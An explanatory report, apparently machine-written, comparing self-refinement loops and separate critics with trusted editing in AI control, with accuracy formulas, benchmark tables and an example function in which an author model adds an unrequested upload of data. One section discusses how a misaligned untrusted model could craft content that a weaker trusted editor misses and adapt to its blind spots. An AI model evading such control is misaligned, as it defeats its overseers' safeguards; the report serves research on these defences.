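# Self-critique and revision loops compared with trusted editing of untrusted outputs

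## What revision loops and trusted editing are

Revision loops and trusted editing are two ways of changing a language model's output before anyone relies on it. In a revision loop, a model criticises a draft, often its own, and then writes another version to make the answer more correct or otherwise better. In trusted editing, a weaker model that its operators trust rewrites parts of a stronger, untrusted model's output to remove material that the stronger model should not have included.

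In both revision loops and trusted editing, a model changes a text, so one edit might serve both aims. A trusted model that searches a program for suspicious lines might also fix ordinary mistakes, leave them alone, or add new ones. Studies of revision, code review and security repair provide relevant measurements, but applying them to trusted editing is an inference, because the faults in those studies are mostly accidental rather than deliberate.

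The *author model* writes the first version of an output. The *editor* changes that output and may be the author model or another model. A *critique* is a written account of what is wrong with an output, which the author or someone else then acts on. An *ordinary error* is an unintentional mistake by the author, such as a wrong index in a loop. *Unwanted content* is material that does not belong in the output, whether or not the output completes the task, such as a data upload the user never requested.

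### The self-refinement loop

Most later work starts from the form of the revision loop in *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). A single model does all the writing under three different prompts, with no further training.

1. **Draft.** The model receives the task and produces a first output.
2. **Critique.** The same model receives the task and its draft, with a prompt that asks for feedback. Examples in the prompt steer it towards feedback that is "actionable", meaning that it names a concrete change, and "specific", meaning that it points to particular phrases or lines.
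3. **Stopping rule.** The loop ends after a set number of rounds, or when the critique contains a stop signal such as a high enough score. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds.
4. **Revision.** If the loop has not ended, the model writes a new version and the process returns to step 2. The prompt for this step contains all earlier drafts and critiques, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake.

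With M for the model, x for the task, y for successive versions and f for successive critiques, the three calls to the model are:

```
draft      y[0]   = M(writing prompt, x)
critique   f[t]   = M(feedback prompt, x, y[t])
revision   y[t+1] = M(revision prompt, x, y[0], f[0], ..., y[t], f[t])
```

One example of self-refinement starts with a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n with a loop. The critique is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula n(n+1)/2, and the revision makes that change in one line. The first version already gave the right answer, so the revision only made it faster. Several other self-refinement tasks, such as making a reply in a conversation more engaging, have no single right answer. Self-refinement therefore covers much more than error correction, although error correction matters most for a comparison with trusted editing.

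A revision loop depends on its critique, because if the model judges a flawed draft to be fine, the loop stops and the error stays. Developers have responded by bringing in evidence from outside the model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that almost every new system of this kind now ties its critique to an external signal, such as the result of running the code or a formal solver.

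### Agents that learn from a failed attempt

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, alternating between observing and acting. Its mistakes may occur many steps before it fails, and revising the final output would not fix them. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by having the agent write down why it failed and start again.

Their design has three components: an actor, an evaluator and a self-reflection model. The actor attempts the task, and the evaluator scores the attempt. The evaluator may be a language model, a hand-written rule or a comparison with a known answer. If the score indicates failure, the self-reflection model reads the record of the attempt and writes a short lesson in plain language, for example that an early action led to later mistakes and that another action would have been better. The program stores this lesson in a memory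 and adds it to the actor's prompt for the next attempt. The cycle ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt.

Shinn and colleagues used a simple rule as one of their evaluators in a text-based household game. The agent had to stop and reflect if it repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or if it took more than 30 actions. For programming tasks, the model wrote its own unit tests, which are small programs that run the code on a chosen input and check the result.

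A reflection agent's memory is short, usually one to three lessons, because the lessons take up room in the prompt. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a reimplementation that still keeps at most three lessons and drops the oldest first. The main difference from self-refinement is that a reflection agent can discard its attempt and keep only the lesson, while self-refinement revises the same draft.

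### Separate critics

In a third arrangement, a model other than the author writes the critique. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built such a model, CriticGPT, at OpenAI and described it in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. It receives a question and an answer, and returns comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the answer. It does not rewrite the answer, and a person reads the comments and decides which to accept.

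To train the critic, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which they could check against the inserted bugs. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which predicts human ratings, and trained the critic to score well on it.

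One of the answers they show is a function that must refuse access to files outside a given directory. It checks only the beginning of the file path, and the critic's comment explains why this is insecure and suggests a sounder check. Nothing suggests that the author model introduced the flaw deliberately, so this report treats it as an ordinary error. Most work on security repair concerns flaws of this sort, which is one reason to be careful in applying its results to an author with bad intentions.

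Critics also report bugs that do not exist. McAleese and colleagues warn that such reports can mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. In their trials, contractors commonly deleted some of the model's comments, and a system that passed every comment straight to an editor would lack that filter.

### Trusted editing

Trusted editing comes from AI control, a branch of safety research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report by Google DeepMind, describes control as safeguards that prevent an AI system from causing harm even if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists rewriting or editing suspicious code from untrusted models among the uses of a capable trusted model. *Toward a Safe Internet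 of Agents* (2025), a survey of agent safety, distinguishes trusted editing, which rewrites an output, from monitoring, which flags it.

"Trusted" is a matter of degree. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as a research frontier having humans and "relatively trusted weaker systems" monitor smarter, untrusted systems, and it notes that nobody has verified the alignment of the overseeing models either. A weaker editor may still recognise a line that doesn't belong in a program it could not have written, but finding a subtle error in the program's logic is harder.

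The same document cautions that developers can use methods for overseeing very capable systems both for safety and to push capabilities beyond what people can monitor. An editor that removed unwanted content and also repaired ordinary errors would be a modest example of this dual use. It would make the product better as well as safer, which would give developers a commercial reason to run it.

### The practices side by side

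The table compares the four practices on five points.

| | Self-refinement | Reflection agent | Separate critic | Trusted editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes** | One model | One model, acting step by step | The model under review | A stronger, untrusted model |
| **Who edits** | The same model | The same model, in a new attempt | A person or model that acts on the critic's comments | A weaker, trusted model |
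| **What triggers an edit** | Each critique, until the stopping rule applies | A failed attempt | A comment that the reader accepts | Suspicion about the output |
| **What the edit is for** | A better output | Success on the next attempt | Repair of errors that the reader might have missed | Removal of unwanted content |
| **How success is scored** | Task score or readers' preference | Task completed, answer matched or tests passed | Known bugs found, false reports, helpfulness | Unwanted content gone, output still useful |

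Much of the difficulty comes from what triggers an edit. An editor that acts on suspicion has little reason to change a wrong index, because it usually looks normal. The editor may also make unnecessary changes to correct code that looks suspicious because it is unusual. Scoring matters too, because a trusted editor can do what its operators want and still return a program that gives wrong answers.

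### One function, three edits

Suppose a user asks for a function that averages the last n readings from a sensor, saves the average to a file and returns it. The author model writes this:

```python
def average_last(readings, n):
    recent = readings[-n:-1]
    mean = sum(recent) / len(recent)
    save_to_file(mean)
    upload(readings, OUTSIDE_ADDRESS)
    return mean
```

The ordinary error is the wrong bound on the slice in the first line of the body. In Python, `readings[-n:-1]` stops just before the final element, so it leaves out the newest reading. For the readings 10, 20, 30 and 40 with n = 3, the function averages 20 and 30 and returns 25 instead of 30. The correct slice is `readings[-n:]`. The upload is unwanted content because the user did not ask for it, and it would be just as unwelcome if the average were right.

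Three editors each revise the function. The first only deletes the upload. The second rewrites the whole function from scratch, with the correct slice and the file save but without the upload. The third corrects the slice and deletes the upload, but also deletes the file save, perhaps because both lines send data out of the function.

| | Returned average | File saved | Upload removed | Extent of the change |
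|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 25 (wrong) | Yes | No | None |
| **First edit** | 25 (wrong) | Yes | Yes | One line |
| **Second edit** | 30 (right) | Yes | Yes | Every line |
| **Third edit** | 30 (right) | No | Yes | Three lines |

The first edit succeeds as trusted editing but fails as debugging. The second achieves both aims, but changing one slice and deleting one line would have been enough. Changing more than the repair needs is called *over-editing*. It did no damage here, but each rewritten line could have introduced a new mistake, and anyone checking the result has to read all of it. The third edit shows why an editor needs the user's request as well as the code, because nothing in the program marks the save as wanted and the upload as unwanted.

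Over many programs, the *fix rate* is the share of wrong outputs that are correct after editing, and the *break rate* is the share of correct outputs that are wrong after editing. The third edit is hard to classify with these rates. If the check covers only the returned average, the edit counts as a fix. If the check also covers the file, the program was wrong before the edit and is still wrong after it, for a different reason, so neither rate records that the editor removed something that worked.

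### Unit tests, Pass@1 and static analysers

An edit's score therefore depends on how it is measured. Code is usually scored with a set of unit tests. A test for the sensor function might call it with the readings 10, 20, 30 and 40 and n = 3, and fail it unless it returns 30. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used unit tests as the basis of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A solution counts as correct only if it passes all the tests. They preferred this to measuring similarity to a reference solution, because very different programs can do the same thing and a wrong program can look much like a right one.

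Their measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions passes. To estimate it for one problem, they draw n solutions (n now counts samples, not readings), count the number c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k solutions picked at random from the n are all failures. They then average over the problems. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, so a problem with 50 passing solutions out of 200 contributes 0.25. *Pass@1* is thus the share of tasks that a model solves with a single sample. A revision loop complicates the count. Shinn and colleagues point out that a system which consults the benchmark's own tests while it debugs can no longer claim a Pass@1 score, which is why their agent wrote its own.

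A program can pass its tests and still be incorrect. If every reading in the test were 20, the faulty sensor function would return 20 and pass. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) measured this effect by extending the HumanEval tests, and Pass@1 fell by up to 19.3%. Tests of the returned value also don't check for the upload, so a version with the right slice and the upload still in place would pass them all. A gain in Pass@1 after editing is therefore evidence that editing fixes ordinary errors, but hardly any evidence that it removes unwanted content.

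The other common tool is the static analyser, a program that scans code for known flaws without running it. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a synthesis of empirical studies, notes that static analysis detects properties that tests do not easily capture, especially maintainability. Security researchers often use CodeQL, which checks code against rules for particular classes of vulnerability. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) explains that an analyser may flag a harmless pattern because its rules are cautious, and may miss a flaw that depends on values present only when the program runs. The paper therefore treats its CodeQL score as only a proxy for security.

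In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) found that CodeQL can miss more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code. They also found that one method for making code safer had reduced a working but vulnerable program to a few import statements and an empty function, which passed the security scan because it had nothing left to flag. An editor that emptied the sensor function would also pass. Dai and colleagues therefore ran the tests and the scans on the same code, so that a program that did nothing would not count as secure.

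Even that combination only partly fits trusted editing. An analyser's rules describe flaws in how code is written. They may miss a competently written upload, because whether it belongs in the code depends on what the user asked for. Fewer warnings after an edit mean, at best, fewer vulnerabilities of the kinds the rules cover.

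## When an edit raises accuracy: a formal account

Editing raises accuracy if the editor repairs more outputs than it breaks. The author model's starting accuracy matters because it determines how many correct and wrong outputs the editor receives. When the author model is accurate, most of those outputs are already correct, so the editor has more chances to break an output than to repair one.

### Accuracy after one pass

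*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) splits a model's ability to correct itself into two probabilities. The *confidence level* (CL) is the chance that a correct answer stays correct after revision, which is 1 minus the break rate. The *critique score* (CS) is the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct, which is the fix rate.

Let A be the share of outputs that are correct before editing. A share CL of these stays correct, which contributes A × CL to the new accuracy. The remaining 1 − A are wrong, and the editor repairs a share CS of them, which contributes (1 − A) × CS. Adding the two gives

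```
new accuracy = A × CL + (1 − A) × CS
change       = (1 − A) × CS − A × (1 − CL)
```

Suppose an editor keeps 95% of correct outputs correct (CL = 0.95) and fixes 20% of wrong ones (CS = 0.20). If the author gets 60 of 100 outputs right, the editor on average breaks 3 and fixes 8, so accuracy rises to 65%. If the author gets 90 right, the same editor breaks 4.5 and fixes 2, so accuracy falls to 87.5%.

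Measured results show the same effect. Yang and colleagues asked models the same question again after their first answer, without outside feedback. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. GPT-4 Turbo changed a smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones (3.2% against 8.3%), but it had so few wrong answers to fix that it lost more correct answers than it gained. If it had started at 71% and had fixed wrong answers and spoiled correct ones at the same rates, its accuracy would have risen by almost five points.

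The one-pass formula holds for any set of outputs on which someone has measured both rates. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls it an exact accounting identity rather than an empirical model, so its agreement with the data used to calculate the rates is not evidence for a theory of revision. The formula is useful because it separates the correction of wrong answers from the corruption of right ones, which a single accuracy figure combines. Reitich illustrates this with a published test in which GPT-4 revised its answers to 200 problems and fell from 191 correct to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, and the totals are consistent with any number of repairs from none to all nine.

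### The break-even point

Some starting accuracy must leave repairs and breakages in balance. Call it U. Setting the new accuracy equal to the old one gives

```
U = U × CL + (1 − U) × CS
U × (1 − CL + CS) = CS
U = CS / (1 − CL + CS)
```

For CL = 0.95 and CS = 0.20, U is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80. The editor raises accuracy for any author whose accuracy is below 80% and lowers it for any author above 80%.

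U is also where accuracy ends up if the editor makes many passes with the same two rates. Subtracting U from both sides of the one-pass formula shows that each pass multiplies the distance from U by CL − CS, here 0.75. After t passes,

accuracy = U − (CL − CS)^t × (U − A)

| Passes | Author at 60% | Author at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| **1** | 65.0% | 87.5% |
| **2** | 68.8% | 85.6% |
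| **5** | 75.3% | 82.4% |
| **10** | 78.9% | 80.6% |

Accuracy approaches 80% for both authors, so the better author loses its advantage. The exception is an editor that never breaks a correct output. Its CL is 1, so U is also 1, and any fix rate above zero eventually brings accuracy to 100%.

Equivalently, editing raises accuracy only when the fix rate exceeds the break rate multiplied by A / (1 − A). Reitich points out that this multiplier grows steeply, from 3 at a starting accuracy of 75% to 19 at 95%. At 95%, an editor that breaks more than about one correct output in 19 lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one. Trusted editing pairs a strong author with a weaker editor, so the starting accuracy, and therefore the multiplier, will often be high.

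### How the two papers tested the model

*Confidence v.s. Critique* tests eleven models on six benchmarks. For open-ended tasks, Yang and colleagues sampled each question ten times from open models and three times from closed ones, and counted how often right and wrong first answers led to right second ones. For multiple-choice tasks with open models, they took these rates directly from the probabilities the model assigned to each option. CL was usually high and CS low. On HumanEval, the programming benchmark, six of the eleven models were less accurate after revision.

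They also found that wording shifts both rates. When they asked Llama3-8B-Instruct "Are you sure?" and told it to reconsider, its fix rate on GSM8K rose from 44.9% to 47.9%, but its break rate rose from 8.3% to 22.3%. By the formula, that turns a seven-point gain in accuracy into a two-point loss. A prompt suggesting that the answer was probably right lowered both rates. Telling a trusted editor to look for suspicious material might raise both, as "Are you sure?" did, although these experiments did not test such an instruction.

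Training can improve both rates together, but the result depends on the choice of examples. Yang and colleagues trained Llama2-7B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. A version trained only on wrong first answers learned to reverse almost every answer. It repaired 98.9% of wrong answers but kept only 1.3% of correct ones, so revision lowered its accuracy from 58.8% to 41.5%. For a version trained on a mixture of right and wrong first answers, revision raised accuracy from 62.4% to 74.0%. A trusted editor trained only on outputs with something to remove would probably also edit outputs that needed no change.

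The formula for repeated passes comes from the same group's *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that CL and CS stay constant from round to round. The group measured the starting accuracy and both rates in a single round, drew the predicted curve, and compared it with five actual rounds of revision for some of the 64 possible pairings of eight models with eight datasets. The curves matched closely, though the group compared them only by eye, on plots.

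In a further test, they chose the first answers themselves so that Llama3-8B-Instruct started at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% accuracy. Its accuracy converged to the same final value each time, as the theory predicts. They directly checked whether the rates stay constant across rounds only for this model, and found that the rates changed very little.

*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) and *MarkovScale* (2026) reach the same limit by treating "correct" and "wrong" as the two states of a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The shared mathematics doesn't make the assumption of constant rates any safer, and *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), which uses the same accounting for teams of agents, describes the limit as an extrapolation.

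Whether the rates stay constant across rounds also depends on how the loop works. Yang and colleagues gave the model only its latest answer in each round, so the round number could not affect the result for a given question. The self-refinement loop of Madaan and colleagues keeps all earlier drafts and critiques in the prompt, so its rates may change as the prompt grows. Trusted editing may involve only one pass, in which case it matters less whether the rates stay constant across rounds than whether they hold for different sets of outputs.

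### Rates change with difficulty

CL and CS are averages, and they weight questions differently. Questions that the author usually gets right dominate CL, and questions that it usually gets wrong dominate CS. An invented example shows how this can mislead. Half of the questions are easy and half are hard:

| | Correct at the start | Break rate | Fix rate | Long-run accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
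| **Easy questions** | 90% | 1% | 60% | 98% |
| **Hard questions** | 30% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| **Pooled, as measured in the first pass** | 60% | 6% | 12% | 67% predicted |

Accuracy rises from 60% to about 61% in the first two passes and then falls to 59%, the average of the two groups' limits, whereas the pooled rates imply a rise to 67%. Varying the starting accuracy would not expose the problem, because each group settles at its own limit wherever it starts.

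Reitich measured an error of this kind. The model Mistral answered arithmetic problems of five depths (numbers of nested operations), then answered them again with another model's worked solution in the prompt. Reitich estimated both rates on two batches of problems and used them to predict accuracy on a third. When the mix of depths was the same, predictions from pooled rates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average. When he reweighted the third batch towards a single depth, the average error was 7.1 points with pooled rates and 3.8 points with separate rates for each depth.

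Break rates also differ between benchmarks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that models broke at most 2.1% of correct answers on SAT questions, but up to 13.25% on two much harder benchmarks, BBEH and HLE. One suggested reason is that models can easily check SAT solutions.

For trusted editing, the strength of the model that wrote the answer probably matters most. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Judges recognised correct answers more reliably on easy problems than on hard ones. They were much worse at spotting errors by strong models than by weak ones, and only slightly better at recognising strong models' correct answers. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes as an explanation that stronger models make "deeper" errors that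 resist correction.

This is a reason to doubt the earlier comparison of a 60% author with a 90% author, which used a fix rate of 0.20 for both. If the better author's remaining errors are harder and the fix rate drops to 0.10, one editing pass lowers accuracy from 90% to 86.5%, and the break-even point falls from 80% to 67%. Zhou and colleagues studied judging rather than editing, so the size of any drop in the fix rate is unknown.

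### Adding a trigger

A trusted editor changes only the outputs it finds suspicious, so the formula needs a term for which outputs those are. This trigger term and the four-state analysis that follows are this report's own reasoning, and the numbers are invented.

Of 100 outputs, 80 are correct. A flag for suspicious material picks out 24 of them, 16 correct and 8 wrong. The editor's break rate and fix rate on flagged outputs are both 0.25, so it breaks 4 correct outputs and fixes 2 wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%.

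The flag in this example is twice as likely to mark a wrong output as a correct one (40% versus 20%). Two-thirds of the outputs it marks are still correct, because correct outputs are four times as common as wrong ones.

In general, an edit after a trigger raises accuracy when

flagged wrong outputs × fix rate > flagged correct outputs × break rate

Here the fix rate would have to be more than twice the break rate. This is the earlier break-even rule applied to accuracy among the flagged outputs, 67% here, instead of overall accuracy. Editing is therefore more favourable when the trigger disproportionately flags wrong outputs. If the trigger is unrelated to correctness, the break-even condition is the same as for editing every output, and the trigger only limits how many outputs are at risk. That limit is still useful, because the same editor would have reduced accuracy to 65% if it had worked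 on all 100 outputs.

Now suppose the editor discards all 24 flagged outputs and writes new ones, half of which are correct. Twelve correct outputs replace the original 16, and accuracy falls to 76%. An editor that starts from scratch raises accuracy only if it succeeds more often than the author did on the same outputs, which here means more than two-thirds of the time. A weaker model will not usually manage this unless the flag happens to select the author's failures.

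The closest measured case is the self-correction gate in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang first had 29 open models revise every answer on three benchmarks, which lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Zhang then trained classifiers to act as the gate, deciding whether to request a revision based on signals from the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer reduced accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only when the classifier allowed it raised accuracy to 86.0%.

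The gate could also remove the benefit of revision. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% on a causal-reasoning benchmark when it revised every answer, but stayed at 56.1% with the gate. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory because he could not confirm that the test data had been kept separate from the choice of gate in every case. The tests also favoured trusted editing, since his classifiers learned from examples of helpful and harmful revisions. A flag for unwanted content detects something different, and may be little help to the editor in finding wrong answers.

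### Four states of an output

Accuracy covers only one of the two aims. An output can be correct or wrong at its task, and separately it can be clean or contain unwanted content. "Correct" here means that the program does what the user asked, apart from any extra material. Suppose that 5 of the 100 outputs contain unwanted content and that the flag catches all five. The 24 flagged outputs then divide as follows:

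| State | Outputs | Flagged | Needed for accuracy | Needed for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct and clean** | 76 | 12 | No change | No change |
| **Correct, with unwanted content** | 4 | 4 | Keep the working part intact | Delete the content |
| **Wrong and clean** | 19 | 7 | Repair the error | No change |
| **Wrong, with unwanted content** | 1 | 1 | Repair the error | Delete the content |

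A single edit can serve both aims only in the last state, in two situations. In the first, the same lines cause both problems. Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts products by price, and the author adds a line that always puts one company's products first. The line is unwanted and also makes the order wrong, so deleting it solves both problems. In the second, an editor that can do the task itself replaces the whole output, which removes both the unwanted content and the error. If the faults lie in different lines, as with the upload and the wrong slice in the sensor function, deleting the unwanted content leaves the error in place.

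A more precise flag would make the system better at removing unwanted content but give it fewer chances to correct wrong outputs. If the flag caught only the five outputs with unwanted content, just one of the 20 wrong outputs would reach the editor, and even perfect editing could raise accuracy by no more than one point. The editor sees the other seven flagged errors only because of false alarms, which also expose 12 correct and clean outputs to damage.

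Operators may still accept some loss of accuracy. In the example, if the editor removes all five pieces of unwanted content, the net loss is two correct outputs. That trade is worthwhile if the operator values one removal at more than 0.4 of a correct output. Zhang includes a similar weight in a formula for self-correction, so that a harmful change can count for more than a helpful one, but he weights the two equally in his experiments. When the unwanted content is an upload of private data, valuing its removal at far more than 0.4 of a correct output seems reasonable.

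### Deliberately placed content

All the measured rates above come from accidental errors. For content that an author placed on purpose, they could be wrong in either direction.

If removal is easier than repair for a weak editor, the fix rate for ordinary errors understates how often it succeeds at removal.

Accidental errors do not depend on who will review them, but a malicious author could choose content that looks ordinary to a weaker editor. The editor could then remove less of it than tests with randomly inserted faults suggest. The author could also change its behaviour once it learned what the editor tends to miss, and previously measured removal rates would no longer apply.

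Intent may also change how outputs are distributed across the four states. If errors and unwanted content occurred independently, an author with 80% accuracy would get the task right in about 80% of the outputs with unwanted content, as in the table. But an author trying to keep its additions from being removed would have a reason to get the rest of the program right, because a program that fails its tests is more likely to be inspected. More of the unwanted content would then be in correct outputs, where an edit can only preserve or reduce accuracy.

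## Experiments in which a model revises its own work

When a model revises its own work, the same model writes and edits the draft, so any gain has to come from rereading the draft or from information obtained after the first attempt, such as a failed test. Early experiments relied mostly on rereading, which produced large gains on tasks that people judge by preference and almost none on arithmetic.

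### Gains in style but not in arithmetic

Madaan and colleagues ran their self-refinement loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. Five of the GPT-4 results show how much the gain depended on the task:

| Task | Measure | First draft | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Replying in a conversation** | Judges' preference | 25.4% | 74.6% |
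| **Writing with 20 to 30 required words** | Coverage of the required words | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| **Making code readable** | Variables with suitable names, as judged by GPT-4 | 27.4% | 56.2% |
| **Making code faster** | Programs optimised | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| **Grade-school arithmetic** | Problems solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The two conversation scores add up to 100% because they are shares of a head-to-head vote. Judges preferred the refined reply about three times in four.

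GPT-4 had little room to improve in arithmetic, but weaker models with more room gained no more than it did. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, and ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the critiques. For 94% of the problems, ChatGPT's critique was that everything looked good, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Even if all the other critiques had pointed to real errors, they would have caught less than a quarter of the wrong answers. When an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five points.

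The quality of the critique also mattered where refinement worked. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to express the opposite opinion, it scored 43.2% with specific critiques and 31.2% with generic ones, and failed completely without any. When the task was to make code faster, its first drafts scored 23.9%, rewrites without a critique scored 24.8%, and rewrites with specific critiques scored 27.5%.

The reflection agents that Shinn and colleagues described in 2023 could learn from an outside evaluator that an attempt had failed, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from reflection and how much from that information.

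### Later tests without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested self-correction without outside feedback in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Their models could fail to improve their reasoning and sometimes changed correct answers to wrong ones. The paper also compared self-correction with sampling several independent answers and taking the most common one. For the same number of model outputs, this voting method could do better.

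Newer models have not removed these doubts. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, ran one round of both loops on five tasks: two sets of competition mathematics, sorting words, finding a checkmate in one move, and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. In their version of Reflexion, the model evaluated its own output. Average accuracy over the five tasks was:

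| Model | First answer | After Self-Refine | After Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 30% | 25% | 23% |
| **GPT-4o** | 34% | 36% | 34% |
| **o3-mini** | 73% | 70% | 72% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 69% | 61% | 55% |

The last two models reason at length before they answer, so extended reasoning alone did not make the loops safe.

The Game of 24 results show the effect of starting accuracy, as the accuracy formula predicts. With Self-Refine, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each repaired a third of their wrong answers, but GPT-4o broke 65% of its correct answers and DeepSeek-R1 broke 45%. GPT-4o's accuracy still rose from 17% to 34%, because it had few correct answers to lose, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 85% to 52%.

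Wan and colleagues used these as baselines for their own method, so they may have tuned them less. With a third baseline, in which the model checked its answer against a list of questions, o3-mini's score on the Game of 24 fell from 87% to 0%, which suggests a fault in the prompt or the scoring. The competition sets are also so small that one problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

In the rival method, the model writes a general description of the task, with its variables and constraints, instead of a critique. It then solves the task again with that description in the prompt. This raised average accuracy for all four models, with GPT-4o-mini going from 30% to 54%. The result gives some support for having an editor work from the user's request instead of only looking for faults in the draft, although this also means changing more of the draft.

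### Revisions that end in another wrong answer

A reviser can also sense that something is wrong and still fail to find the right answer. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, repeated the design of Huang and colleagues to measure how often this happens. A model answered a question, and a second prompt asked it to review and revise its answer. They also tested debate, in which three copies of a model read one another's answers over five rounds. They sorted the results into four "regimes":

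| Regime | First answer | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| **Boundary** | Right | Keeps it |
| **Inherit-propagate** | Wrong | Keeps it |
| **Detect-correct** | Wrong | Changes it to the right answer |
| **Detect-miscorrect** | Wrong | Changes it to another wrong answer |

Nilayam and colleagues did not define a separate regime for cases where the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one. They considered these cases rare and counted them under detect-miscorrect.

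Each of the 14 reported cohorts combines a model, a benchmark and a method. In every cohort, most changed answers ended up wrong (53% to 94%). Eight cohorts test debate, and the other six test self-correction, where the range is 65% to 89%. For example, GPT-4.1 changed 21.7% of its answers on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Two-thirds of the changed answers were wrong, and its accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5%.

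Nilayam and colleagues report that under 2% of all changes were to correct answers, which does not fit their own accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 changed about 21.7 of every 100 GPQA answers, and about 7.4 of the new answers were right. If nearly all the changes had been to wrong answers, accuracy would have risen by about seven points. It fell by two, so about 9.4 changes must have turned a right answer into a wrong one. That is more than two-fifths of the changes, and it implies a fix rate of about 22% and a break rate of about 14%.

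The difference affects their conclusion that extra rounds cannot raise accuracy as long as most changes end in a wrong answer. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy, so a model could get most of its changes wrong and still improve, provided it left its correct answers alone. In their debate test on competition mathematics, 84% of GPT-4.1's changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose by 8.5 points, which they attribute partly to the majority vote among the copies. The 53% to 94% range is better taken as evidence that a revised answer may still be wrong.

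The range also depends on what counts as a change. A program compared the text of the two answers, so replacing 12π with 37.7 counted as detecting an error. Looser and stricter matching on the affected benchmark gave a range of 51% to 92%, which does not change the main pattern.

Models differed widely in how readily they changed their answers. GPT-4.1 changed 10.2% of its answers on hard mathematics problems, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, with similar starting accuracy, changed 1.2%. If trusted editors differ in the same way, the choice between two equally skilled editors will still affect how many outputs are changed and possibly made worse.

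All the models ran without extended reasoning, which the researchers explicitly switched off for Gemini. The results therefore don't show how current models perform when they can reason at length before revising. The losses of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 in the tests by Wan and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, but those models are well behind the current frontier.

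### Revision with complete and correct feedback

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2024) found that the quality of feedback limits how well a model can repair its own code. A failed repair could therefore mean that the feedback described the error poorly, or that the model could not act on good feedback. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by giving the model perfect feedback.

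In one experiment, 19 models did writing tasks with rules that a program can check. One group of tasks required an exact number of words and certain phrases. Another required particular words, sometimes in particular places. The third required a set number of sentences that avoided forbidden words or stayed within length limits. After each draft, the program listed every violation, for example that the text had 112 words instead of 120. The model could revise up to eight times, and the loop stopped as soon as a draft met every rule.

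Average success over the three groups ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The exact-length tasks separated the models most clearly:

| Model | First draft | After 1 revision | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 5.2% | 32.4% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 3.5% | 12.5% | 56.5% | 79.4% |
| **Qwen3.7 Plus** | 2.9% | 8.4% | 26.3% | 43.0% |
| **Qwen3 14B** | 2.3% | 5.2% | 14.0% | 15.6% |

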